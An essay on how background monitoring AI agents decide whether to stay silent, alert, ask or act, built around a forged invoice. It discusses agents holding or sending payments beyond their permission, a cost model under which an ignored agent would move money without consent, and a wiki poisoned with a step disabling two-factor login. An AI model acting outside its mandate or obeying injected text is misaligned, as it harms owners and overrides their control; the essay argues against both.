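# When an unprompted monitoring AI should alert, act or stay silent

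## What a background monitoring agent is and what it can do

A monitoring agent is an AI system that watches a stream of events, such as incoming mail, calendar changes, payments or server logs, and decides for itself whether any of them deserves a response. A chatbot, the more familiar kind of AI system, answers a user who has already chosen the subject and the time and is there to read the reply. A monitoring agent has to decide what to raise and when, without knowing whether its owner is there to read it. It may find nothing worth mentioning for weeks and then come across something its owner would badly want to know, or would be annoyed to hear about at that hour. Unlike a chatbot, it is usually working correctly when it returns nothing.

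Automated monitoring is much older than AI agents. A smoke detector or a bank's fraud filter responds to a condition that an engineer specified in advance. Newer agents run on large language models, which can interpret ordinary writing such as emails, so the condition can be as loose as "anything urgent". This makes them useful for problems nobody foresaw, but it also leaves much more to their judgment.

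*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent proactive when it tries to meet a need or prevent a problem "without an explicit request". It sorts this work by trigger: a request already under way, an outside event, or a review that the agent starts on its own. Monitoring covers the last two. Some background agents do only what they are asked. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents*, for example, describes a program in which a person hands over a task and the agent comes back when it has finished or got stuck. The harder questions arise when nobody has asked for the work.

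### How the agent wakes and sleeps

A background monitoring agent spends most of its time asleep, though it feels "always-on" to the user and developers often describe it that way. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, describes the cycle. The agent uses no computing time on the model while it sleeps. When an event arrives or a timer goes off, the agent wakes, receives the event, does its work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, written for customers who host agents on that company's network, likewise describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Saved data and schedules remain while the agent sleeps, but anything the program held only in working memory can be lost.

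A background monitoring agent works in a series of short checks instead of watching continuously. Anything it doesn't save after one check is missing from the next.

Anthropic names five parts that surround the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox and timers determine whether the agent looks at all. The inbox is a durable list where every event source writes events and a worker program picks them up. Without it, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Timers wake the agent when nothing new has arrived and let it postpone a decision until a later check.

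The decision to speak depends mainly on the other three parts. Memory holds whatever the agent can compare an event with, such as a supplier's earlier bank details or a record that it raised the same matter yesterday. Permissions determine what it may do besides speaking. They are part of its standing mandate, the instructions and permissions it is given in advance for working when nobody is present. The outbox carries messages to a person, and its settings determine whether a message makes a phone buzz at night or appears in the next day's digest.

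OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, shows how the parts work together. By default, a timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes (every hour with some kinds of account). The agent reads a short checklist, if the owner has written one; the first item on the sample checklist is to check the inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards without showing the owner. If something does need attention, the agent can set a "notify" field to true and supply the text of an alert, a message meant to get a person's attention right away.

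A few settings arguably matter as much as the model's judgment. The default delivery target is "none", so if the agent wakes and decides that something is urgent, its alert goes to no outside channel unless the owner has picked one. An owner can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. This keeps heartbeats from disturbing the owner at night, but it also means the timer will not wake the agent before morning.

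Including more context in each heartbeat also costs more. A heartbeat that carries the whole conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process and developers pay for), while one that starts a fresh session uses 2,000 to 5,000. With a heartbeat every half hour, that is 4.8 million tokens a day against 240,000 at most. But an agent that starts fresh can't use what its owner said in an earlier conversation, such as that a supplier was changing banks, unless someone saved that fact where the agent would find it.

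Agents of this kind became mass products in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that keeps working after its user closes the app and makes suggestions unprompted. OpenAI followed within weeks with its own version, Dots, described in Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reported Sensor Tower estimates that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days. Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from the weeks after the launch, counted just over 3 million people who prompted the agent at least once a week.

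Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents to falling prices and to models that are better at judging when to check in with the user. The price claim is easier to check. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

### An invoice at 2 a.m.

For example, a small firm might give a monitoring agent access to its mail and payments. At 2 a.m., without being asked to check, the agent finds that an invoice from a known supplier has new bank details. The firm's $20,000 payment is scheduled for 6 a.m.

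The account number on a supplier's invoice may differ from the last one because the supplier has changed banks, or because a fraudster has imitated the supplier or broken into its mailbox and sent an invoice with their own account. The invoice alone may not show which happened. The agent has four hours before the money leaves, so on a half-hourly timer it can check seven more times.

Its possible responses run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

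| Response | What it could mean for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent goes back to sleep and the payment leaves at 6 a.m. |
| Log entry | The agent notes the changed account in its activity record, where someone may find it later. |
| Later summary | The owner reads about the change in a morning briefing, after the money has gone. |
| Question | The agent leaves a message asking whether the owner knows about the new details. |
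| Alert | The owner's phone rings at 2 a.m. with the amount, both account numbers and the deadline. |
| Prepared draft | The agent sets up a hold on the payment, or writes an email to the supplier, and the owner only has to approve it. |
| Reversible action | The agent holds the payment itself and tells the owner how to release it. |
| Irreversible action | The agent sends the $20,000 to the old account, or permanently deletes the invoice. |
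| Report to an outsider | The agent contacts the bank's fraud desk, the police or the supplier. |

Most of the quieter responses already exist as product features. Muse logs what it has done and plans to do in a complete audit trail. ChatGPT Pulse, as Platformer described it, works in the background and summarizes its results later in a daily set of updates. OpenClaw's sample checklist has the agent write down what is missing when a task is blocked and ask about it next time. This defers the question to a convenient moment, which in the invoice case may well come after 6 a.m.

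The order is rough because it mixes two kinds of intrusion. Up to the alert, each step takes more of the owner's attention. From the draft onwards, each step takes more of the decision out of the owner's hands. Owners may weigh these differently. One who hates being woken might mind a silent hold on one payment less than a phone call at 2 a.m., while another might prefer the call. A hold can also do harm even though it is reversible. If the new details are genuine, the supplier gets paid late and may withhold the next delivery. Writing to the supplier carries a risk too, because if the agent replies to the address on a forged invoice, the fraudster learns that someone has noticed.

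Oh and colleagues use a coarser scale of three depths: prepare, suggest and execute. They put preparing first because they define it as gathering material without showing it to anyone or changing anything. Showing the owner a draft that is ready to send goes further, since it narrows the choice to yes or no. They also count deferring work and taking no additional step as actions. An agent that sets a timer for 5 a.m. looks from the outside just like one that has dismissed the matter, but it will check again while the payment can still be stopped.

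Permissions limit which of these actions an agent can take. An agent that can read the payments system but not change it cannot hold the transfer, however sure it is. With Muse, users choose how much access the agent gets to each app, such as whether it may read mail or also send it. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that they can adjust how proactive it is. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, which determines whether an action Muse suggests is allowed, blocked or sent to the user for approval. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex, which is presumably why lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised can go ahead without a new request.

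How far an agent intervenes matters separately from whether it is right. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after the agent intervened just once at a depth the person did not want, even when the task came out correctly. The participants judged scenarios rather than living with an agent for months, so the size of the effect in daily use is uncertain. Still, an agent could be right about the forged invoice and lose its owner's trust because of how it handled it.

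### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whether the agent was right to respond is easier to score, at least once the facts are known. There are four possible outcomes.

| | There was a real problem | There was no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responded | Hit | False alarm |
| The agent stayed silent | Miss | Correct silence |

If the invoice is forged, calling the owner in time is a hit, and saying nothing is a miss. If the supplier really has changed banks, the same call is a false alarm, and saying nothing is a correct silence.

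The table doesn't account for time, which matters a good deal in this case. A log entry that nobody reads before 6 a.m., or an item in the morning briefing, is in practice a miss, even though the agent noticed the problem and recorded it accurately.

Whether an alert counts as a hit or a false alarm also depends on how the "problem" is defined. Suppose the owner phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice and learns that the change is genuine. The alert was a false alarm if the problem is fraud, but a hit if the problem is that $20,000 was about to go to an account nobody had verified.

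Once a definition is fixed and enough cases are counted, three quantities describe how an agent performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that concern a real problem, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of real problems that produce an alert, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. The base rate is the share of all watched events that are real problems, and it is a property of the events, not the agent.

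The base rate has a larger effect on precision than most people expect. Take an invented agent that watches 10,000 events, of which 1 in 100 is a real problem. It catches 90% of the real problems and wrongly alerts on 5% of the harmless events. That gives 90 hits, 10 misses and 495 false alarms. Its recall is 90%, which sounds excellent, but its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Now let real problems be ten times rarer, 1 in 1,000, and leave the agent exactly as it was. It produces 9 hits and about 500 false alarms, so precision drops below 2%. In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the share of harmless events that set off an alert and *b* the base rate, then

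precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. Making an agent alert more readily usually raises both *r* and *f*, so better recall tends to come with lower precision. A plain count of correct decisions doesn't show any of this. In the second stream, an agent that never alerts is right about 99.9% of events but has a recall of zero.

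The base rate also depends on which events are counted. Forged invoices are presumably very rare among all the messages a small firm receives. They must be much more common among messages that change a known supplier's bank details a few hours before a large payment, but the firm's owner is unlikely to know how much more common, and the agent may not know either. Even an agreed figure would not settle what the agent should do at 2 a.m., because the decision also depends on how much worse it is to lose $20,000 than to make a needless phone call, and on the fact that the owner never asked the agent to check.

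## Whom the agent serves when nobody gave it the task

The owner in the invoice example never asked the agent to look at bank details. An email triggered the agent at 2 a.m., and the sender may be a thief.

An AI agent gets its authority from a principal, a person or organisation that it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. When someone types a request to a chatbot, the request both starts the work and authorises it. A monitoring agent's work starts with an event, which is only data and can't authorise anything. If a timer starts the work, the owner who set it has agreed to let the agent look, but hasn't said what the agent should do with a finding. The authority to respond must come from somewhere else, usually from instructions that somebody wrote weeks or months earlier without the specific finding in mind.

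### Principals in the developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should treat instructions, and both documents separate data from commands. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source. The Spec's fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Quoted text, files and tool outputs come last and have no authority. This last group includes any email a monitoring agent fetches and the model's own earlier messages, so a note the agent left itself yesterday ("hold anything from this supplier") does not by itself authorise anything today.

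OpenAI defines the user's slot in the message format partly as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model, so the software that triggers an agent may put an incoming email where a request from the owner would go. Unless the software marks the email as quoted material, the agent has to work out from context that nobody has asked it for anything.

A principal can lend authority to data. If the owner writes "do whatever my accountant asks by email", the accountant's emails have authority because the owner gave it to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a clarification from October 2025 that goes a little further by letting a model sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Lent authority becomes unreliable when someone can tamper with the channel it comes through. In one of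 the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security steps on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that switches off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and ask. An agent working at night can do the same, but it may wait hours for an answer.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work.

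*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) names three kinds of principal for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on the models) and users. It classes documents, search results and tool results as "conversational inputs", and says Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and then act on what its principals want.

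Askell and colleagues also recognise that some operators run automated pipelines with no human involved. They still want the model to assume that a person may be there in real time unless the operator or the context indicates otherwise, because wrongly assuming that nobody is there is the riskier error. This is a sensible rule for how a model treats people, since a model that thinks it is talking to a machine might leave out a safety warning that somebody needed. But it is a poor guide to timing. If the invoice agent assumes that its owner is reading, it will ask a question, and the payment will go out at 6 a.m. while it waits for an answer. A monitoring agent should probably write every message for a human reader but plan on getting no reply before the deadline.

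In September 2026, Microsoft published its own draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it intends to guide its models from 2027. The code aims to keep humans in meaningful control, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). THE Journal reported that Microsoft ranks human control above finishing a task and wants a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would mean that if the invoice agent lacks permission to hold the payment, it shouldn't look for another way to do so. But the owner, the bookkeeper and the company that supplied the agent might all give it different instructions, and a preference for human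 control doesn't determine whose it should follow.

These documents all describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic concede that their models may not behave as intended.

### Four candidates

The obvious candidate for whom the agent serves is the person who set it up. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American law on people who act for others, an agency relationship begins when one person shows that she wants another to act for her, under her control, and the other agrees. The person who configured the agent is the only one who has done anything like this, and their words may be the only evidence of what anybody wanted.

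But people often have someone else set up their software. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper installed the agent, had its alerts sent to himself, and then replaced the supplier's account number with his own. An agent that served whoever set it up would report the theft only to him.

So the owner of the account looks like a better answer. The $20,000 is the owner's, and the bookkeeper's instructions count because the owner gave him authority, so he can't pass on more than he was given. But an owner may never write to the agent, or even know it exists. Askell and colleagues define principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to *and* on whose behalf it should act. One person usually fits both parts of this definition in a chat, but in background work they can be different people. When a daughter sets up an agent to watch her elderly father's bank account, for example, she gives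 all the instructions but the money is his. The definition does not settle which of them the agent should side with if they disagree.

The organisation that deployed the agent has a reasonable claim to be the one it serves, partly because the organisation remains when employees leave. Somebody also has to answer for what the agent does, and operators accept that responsibility when they agree to Anthropic's usage policies. Both AI companies generally give the operator's or developer's instructions priority over the user's when they conflict.

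A company may want its agent to stay silent about things the user needs to hear. Askell and colleagues allow an operator to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against them, and they count withholding information in ways that damage users' interests as crossing that line. This limit matters more for a monitoring agent than for a chatbot. A bank might give its customers an agent to watch their accounts and instruct it never to mention overdraft fees. A customer who asks a chatbot about fees at least notices when it won't answer, and Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with. But when a monitoring agent doesn't mention a fee, the customer won't notice the omission, because the agent is also silent when nothing is wrong.

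The last candidates are the people affected by what the agent sees. In the invoice case, they include the supplier, who may be waiting for its money and may not know that someone is imitating it. These people bear some of the consequences but had no say in the agent's setup. The agent may sometimes be the only one able to notice that they are in trouble.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the interests of people affected by a model's actions count, but neither makes those people principals. Askell and colleagues give the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Newsroom America reports that "care", one of the five values OpenAI lists in the 2026 revision of its Spec, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI writes in an explainer on the Spec that benefiting humanity is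 the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The 2025 Spec also bars models from taking up law enforcement or whistleblowing as a goal of their own.

I think there is a good reason for this beyond caution.

A stream of events affects many people, most of whom the agent can't consult, and they want incompatible things. For example, a genuine supplier wants to be paid on time, while the firm wants to be sure where the money is going. An agent that decided for itself whom to serve would in practice answer to nobody, and no owner could predict what it would do with access to a mailbox.

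The four answers can be combined into one rule. The agent serves the owner of the affairs it watches. The person who set it up can instruct it on the owner's behalf, within the authority the owner gave them, but loses that authority if the evidence suggests they are working against the owner. The deploying organisation limits what both can ask for, and other people's interests limit how the agent may do its work. None of the three companies states the rule in this form, and an agent will often not know who the owner is. Still, the rule means that a payments agent needs to be set up with a second person to alert, in case the first is the one it suspects.

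### Three kinds of mandate

Identifying whom the agent serves doesn't settle what that person wants. The owner may have named a condition to watch for, asked the agent more generally to look for ways to help, or given it no instructions.

An owner who says "Tell me if a supplier's bank details change" has already decided that this is worth hearing about, so the agent mainly has to judge whether it has happened and how soon the owner needs to know. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar example in the October 2026 Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. That agent is in an easier position because it makes the payments itself, so no money leaves while it waits for an answer. The invoice agent is watching a payment that somebody else scheduled, and asking the owner a question does not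 stop the payment.

Suppose an owner has asked a payments agent to watch for a problem with bank details, and the agent notices that the firm is about to pay the same invoice twice. The owner's request doesn't imply that the agent should stay silent about everything else. Askell and colleagues write that when a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. By the same reasoning, the agent should mention the double payment without acting on it. This reasoning is weaker when what the agent notices has less to do with the request. An owner who wants to hear about bank details may not want the payments agent to mention that an employee has been writing to recruiters.

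An open brief, such as "look out for ways to help me", widens what the agent may look for and propose much more than what it may do. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should never pursue goals on its own in ways that its instructions neither state nor logically dictate. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not message them itself.

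The same version requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" before a model acts independently. OpenAI compared this, in its release notes, to a consultant working under a scope of work for a client. The scope has to settle three matters:

- which sub-goals the model may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used;
- when the model must pause for clarification or approval.

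The instruction "Look out for ways to help me" settles none of them. OpenAI allowed no exception for actions that fall outside the scope but seem to be in the user's best interest. The model should tell the user about such an action and ask for a wider scope.

An agent may know its owner well enough to predict the owner's answer. In a passage of the 2026 revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model may help people reflect on what they want, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. An agent that is 95% sure its owner would approve a hold on the payment therefore still does not have the owner's approval.

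A good human secretary acts on such forecasts every day, but has usually earned that latitude over years of working with the same person, who could correct each mistake. The strict rule could cost the owner $20,000 in the invoice case. An owner who finds that too high can avoid most of the cost by telling the agent beforehand, "If you suspect fraud and can't reach me, hold the payment until I reply."

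An agent may also have no instructions that cover the matter. For example, a firm gives it access to the mailbox to arrange meetings, and it comes across the forged invoice while doing so. Its permissions are weak evidence of what anyone wants it to look out for. It also can't treat past requests as standing instructions. KIberblick reports that under the 2026 Spec, a request made in one context does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, so an owner who asked the agent in May to check one invoice has not asked it to check every invoice since.

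The developers' general principles seem to conflict here. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "forthright", which means volunteering information when it reasonably concludes that the user would want it. According to KIberblick's quotations from the new Spec, OpenAI does not want a model to mention context "merely because it is available", and asks it to weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information, misreadings and the wrong audience. Both would favour telling the owner about the forged invoice, since hardly any owner would prefer not to know. They are more likely to differ on small matters, such as a subscription the owner seems to have stopped using.

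### The duty to inform

Human agents also face situations where nobody gave them the task, and American law has a rule for this. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the agent has reason to know the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The duty doesn't apply if the principal has indicated that they don't want the information, or if passing it on would breach a superior duty to someone else.

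The forged invoice that the scheduling agent comes across has nothing to do with arranging meetings, so it is hardly material to the agent's duties. But the owner would plainly wish to know about it, and that is enough to create a duty to tell them. The duty would weaken if the owner had written "never contact me about money, my partner deals with it", although the partner would then be the natural person to tell. "Reasonable effort" does not obviously require a phone call at 2 a.m., but it is hard to see how an agent has made a reasonable effort if it knows about the 6 a.m. deadline and reports the invoice in a 9 a.m. summary.

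Section 8.11 creates a duty to inform but no power to act. An accountant who discovers a suspicious payment while preparing a client's tax return should call the client, but the discovery doesn't give the accountant the right to move the client's money. It seems right that an agent that nobody assigned the task should also report what it finds and go no further.

There are two reasons to be careful with the analogy. First, the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the section does not bind an AI system. Second, and probably more important, a human agent comes across a few such facts in a year, while software that reads every message could find dozens a day that its owner would, in some loose sense, want to have. OpenAI's 2025 Spec counts even generating text as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money. For a monitoring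 agent, then, the useful version of the legal test is whether the owner would want the fact enough to accept this particular interruption.

### A mandate that has gone stale

In March the owner tells the agent, "Ignore changes to this supplier's bank details, they're switching banks." The supplier switches. In November the forged invoice arrives with yet another account number. The March instruction is still in the agent's memory, and if the agent follows it literally, it will not report the change.

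Under the Restatement of Agency, however, an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when deciding how to act, which may be long after the principal spoke. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. The March instruction covered one move to one new bank, and it lapsed when the move was complete. OpenAI's principle about one-off requests leads to the same result.

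The 2025 Spec, however, says that when it is unclear whether the subject has changed, a model should by default lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies, with the time between messages as one clue. This default works well for a conversation that lasts an afternoon, but after eight months the elapsed time ought to outweigh it.

OpenAI also required every scope of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Stopping is safe for an agent that books flights, but it may be the worst thing a monitoring agent can do, because the owner still believes it is watching and takes its silence as good news. It would be safer to let the agent's permissions to act expire on a fixed date, keep its permission to report, and have it warn the owner before any monitoring ends.

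Instructions to ignore something deserve particular suspicion as they age. Askell and colleagues advise more caution about instructions that unlock new behaviour than about those that make Claude more conservative. In a monitoring agent, "Ignore this supplier" is the riskier kind, even though it looks conservative because the agent does less. It stops the agent from doing the one thing it is for, and nobody sees the effect until something goes wrong.

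In November, the agent should tell the owner about the new account number and mention the March instruction, so that the owner can see why it might have stayed silent. It should not conclude that an owner who has become more worried about fraud would now want payments held. New facts can justify asking whether an old instruction still applies, but they don't authorize anything the owner never permitted. The agent also shouldn't ask too often, because some owners mean "never" when they write it, and questioning every old instruction each month would produce constant false alarms about the agent's own settings. Asking once, when the facts have changed, and saving the answer seems about right.

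The recipient can go out of date as well. If the bookkeeper who set up the agent left in June, its alerts may be going to a mailbox that nobody opens. An instruction that names a role, such as "whoever approves payments this week", still works after a resignation, as long as someone keeps the list of roles current.

### A shared agent and a colleague's mistake

A building firm gives a team one agent, which can read the team's shared files and talk with each member privately. On Wednesday it notices that an estimator has typed $48,000 instead of $84,000 in a quote that goes to a client on Friday. It could tell the estimator, who would correct the figure, or the manager, who would learn that the estimator nearly cost the firm $36,000.

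In Anthropic's terms, the firm is the operator, and the manager and the estimator are both users when they talk to the agent. If the manager also wrote the agent's standing instructions, she did so on the operator's behalf, and those instructions take precedence over the estimator's wishes in most conflicts. But if the instructions don't mention mistakes, her seniority in the firm does not by itself entitle her to every finding.

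The argument for telling the manager is serious. The firm deployed the agent and bears the loss, the manager is responsible for the quotes, and only someone who hears about all the errors can notice that the same person makes one every week. A human assistant employed by the firm would owe the firm, not the estimator, a duty to inform.

But the firm most urgently needs a correct quote, and the estimator can provide one fastest. She may also know that $48,000 is right because the client dropped half the work, in which case a message to the manager would report her for a mistake she hadn't made. The agent can tell her first and still go to the manager on Thursday if nothing has changed, but it can't take back a message to the manager. In the longer term, a team that expects the agent to report every slip will presumably keep its drafts where the agent can't read them, and the agent will then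 catch fewer errors, though this is a guess about how people behave.

This favours telling the estimator first, as long as there is time and the mistake looks innocent. If she is away until Monday, the agent should tell whoever can correct the quote before Friday, and the message need only give the figure and the deadline. If the evidence suggests that she lowered the price on purpose for a friend, telling her first would give her a chance to hide it, and the firm has a much stronger claim to be told.

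Where the agent learned of the problem also matters. Under OpenAI's 2026 Spec, models should respect what it calls contextual integrity, meaning that information that is fitting in a private reply may be out of place in a message to others. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the example of a user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant and now asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message must not reveal the pregnancy. Similarly, the team can already see a wrong figure in a shared file, so the agent could raise it with others even if the estimator had said in a private chat that she mistyped it because she hadn't slept. But the agent should leave that reason out of its message.

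A firm can decide, perhaps for good business reasons, that all pricing errors go to the manager, but it will have trouble keeping that rule secret. If the estimator asks the agent whether it told her manager, Askell and colleagues would allow it to decline to answer but not to lie about it, and she could probably guess from the refusal that it had. The firm would do better to explain the rule to the team on the day it installs the agent.

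## When an alert is worth its cost

Whether an owner would want to be interrupted depends partly on how likely the problem is, how much they could lose, and how disruptive the alert would be. A possible $20,000 loss may justify a phone call even when fraud is unlikely, while a $20 loss probably doesn't justify one at 2 a.m. even when fraud is certain. Weighing the possible loss against the disruption gives a threshold, which is the probability of a problem above which a given response is worthwhile.

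### The threshold for an alert

Let *p* be the probability that the invoice is forged, and *L* the loss if nobody stops the payment. An alert takes some of the owner's attention, *a*, whether or not the invoice is forged. It doesn't always work, because the owner may sleep through the call or decide the matter can wait, so let *h* be the share of the loss that a warned person averts on average.

Staying silent then costs *pL* on average, and alerting costs *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + *a*. Alerting is cheaper if

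*p* > *a* / (*hL*).

Suppose *L* is the $20,000 payment, *h* is 0.6, and the call takes $10 worth of the owner's attention. If the invoice is forged, the call prevents an average of $12,000 in losses, so the threshold is 10 / 12,000, or about 0.08%. The agent should call even if the chance of forgery is only 1 in 1,200, far below the point where most people would find the invoice suspicious.

Signal detection theory, which studies how an observer should tell a signal from noise, expresses the same rule in terms of evidence. The agent starts from the base rate *b* and works out how many times likelier its evidence is if the invoice is forged than if it is genuine. With a threshold of *t*, it should alert if this ratio exceeds

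[(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*t* / (1 − *t*)].

If 1 in 10,000 such events is a fraud, the evidence has to be about 8 times more likely when the event is a fraud than when it isn't to justify the call. If 1 in 100 is a fraud, the agent should call without further evidence, since 1% is already above the threshold. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a forum post on the same problem, derives a cut-off that depends only on the event's probability and the ratio of the costs, so doubling both the loss and the cost of attention doesn't change the cut-off.

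Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers help unasked. His test system, LookOut, read each email a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

A monitoring AI needs four values to choose between acting and not acting: one for each choice when the person wants the help, and one for each when they don't. The expected values of acting and not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the person wants the help, and they cross at the threshold above which acting is better. Asking adds a third line. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a question also delays help the person wants. Asking therefore tends to be best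 at middling probabilities, between a lower threshold where it becomes better than not acting and an upper one where acting becomes better than asking.

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that missing a real need does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. But LookOut's user was sitting at the computer and could easily dismiss a question. The invoice agent is calling someone who is probably asleep, so the decision to call depends heavily on *h*.

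Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, work out both the cost and the benefit in more detail. They average the cost of an interruption over what the person may be doing. If the owner is 80% likely to be asleep, when a call costs $12, and 20% likely to be awake, when it costs $2, the average is the $10 used above. They count as benefit only what an alert adds to what the person would have found without it. Suppose the owner sometimes checks payments at 5 a.m. and would avert 20% of the loss that way. The call then averts an additional 40% of the loss rather than 60%, and the threshold rises to 0.125%.

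### When a hold beats a call

The agent might also hold the payment itself. Suppose a hold averts a share *k* of the loss if the invoice is forged and does damage *D* if it is genuine. On average it gains *pkL* − (1 − *p*)*D* over doing nothing, while a call gains *phL* − *a*. The hold is better if

*pkL* − (1 − *p*)*D* > *phL* − *a*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*D* − *a*) / ((*k* − *h*)*L* + *D*).

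Let *k* be 0.95, since a hold nearly always works, and let *D* be $500, to cover a late fee and an annoyed supplier. The threshold is then 490 / 7,500, or about 6.5%. On cost alone, the agent should stay silent below 0.08%, call between 0.08% and 6.5%, and hold the payment above that.

The owner may have stopped reading most alerts. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which extra false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow advice. The table shows how both thresholds change as *h* falls.

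| Share of the loss a warned owner averts (*h*) | Call above | Hold above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08% | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.17% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.02 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

When *h* drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the probability needed to justify a call rises sixfold. That seems right, because a call that nobody answers is worth little. But the threshold for a hold falls by more than half, because the alternative to holding has become worse. Once *h* is below about 0.02, calling is never the best choice, and the agent should go straight from silence to a hold.

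This would be a perverse way to decide what an agent may do. An agent that makes many needless calls teaches its owner to ignore it, and the less the owner listens, the stronger its case for moving the owner's money without asking. An owner who stops answering hasn't consented to this, and may be ill, on holiday or fed up with the agent.

### Permission as a separate limit

A designer could try to fix this by adding a penalty for unauthorised action to the costs. With a $5,000 penalty on every hold and *h* back at 0.6, the agent would have to be 73% sure of fraud before holding the $20,000 payment. But if the payment were $200,000, the same penalty would let the agent hold it when it was less than 8% sure. A large enough sum outweighs any fixed penalty, and an owner is likely to care most about being asked when the sum is large.

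*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) treats permission as a limit instead. In its framework, the agent chooses between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting in a single decision. The agent first discards any action that it has no permission to take or whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed limit. It then weighs the costs and benefits of only the remaining actions.

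The framework records in a ledger what the agent may do, to what, for which purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the owner giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger. A prediction that the owner would agree doesn't count, as in OpenAI's 2026 Spec.

Tang and colleagues also show why the probability of a problem isn't always enough to choose a response. Two alerts about equally likely frauds can differ in value if one is clear and the other is confusing. Part of the value of staying silent is that the AI can look again later.

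Respecting the limit can be expensive. If the invoice is 50% likely to be forged, a hold is worth $9,250 on average and a call $5,990, so limiting the agent to calls loses the owner $3,260 on average. If *h* is 0.1, the loss grows to $8,260. The owner can avoid this loss by authorising holds in advance, and a designer can reduce it by finding a channel the owner still answers.

### A hundred false alarms for each real problem

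A threshold as low as 0.08% can allow many false alarms when there are many events. Suppose an agent at a larger company watches 10,000 events a day, one of which is fraud. If it catches 99% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day for one true alert, so each alert has about a 1% chance of being real.

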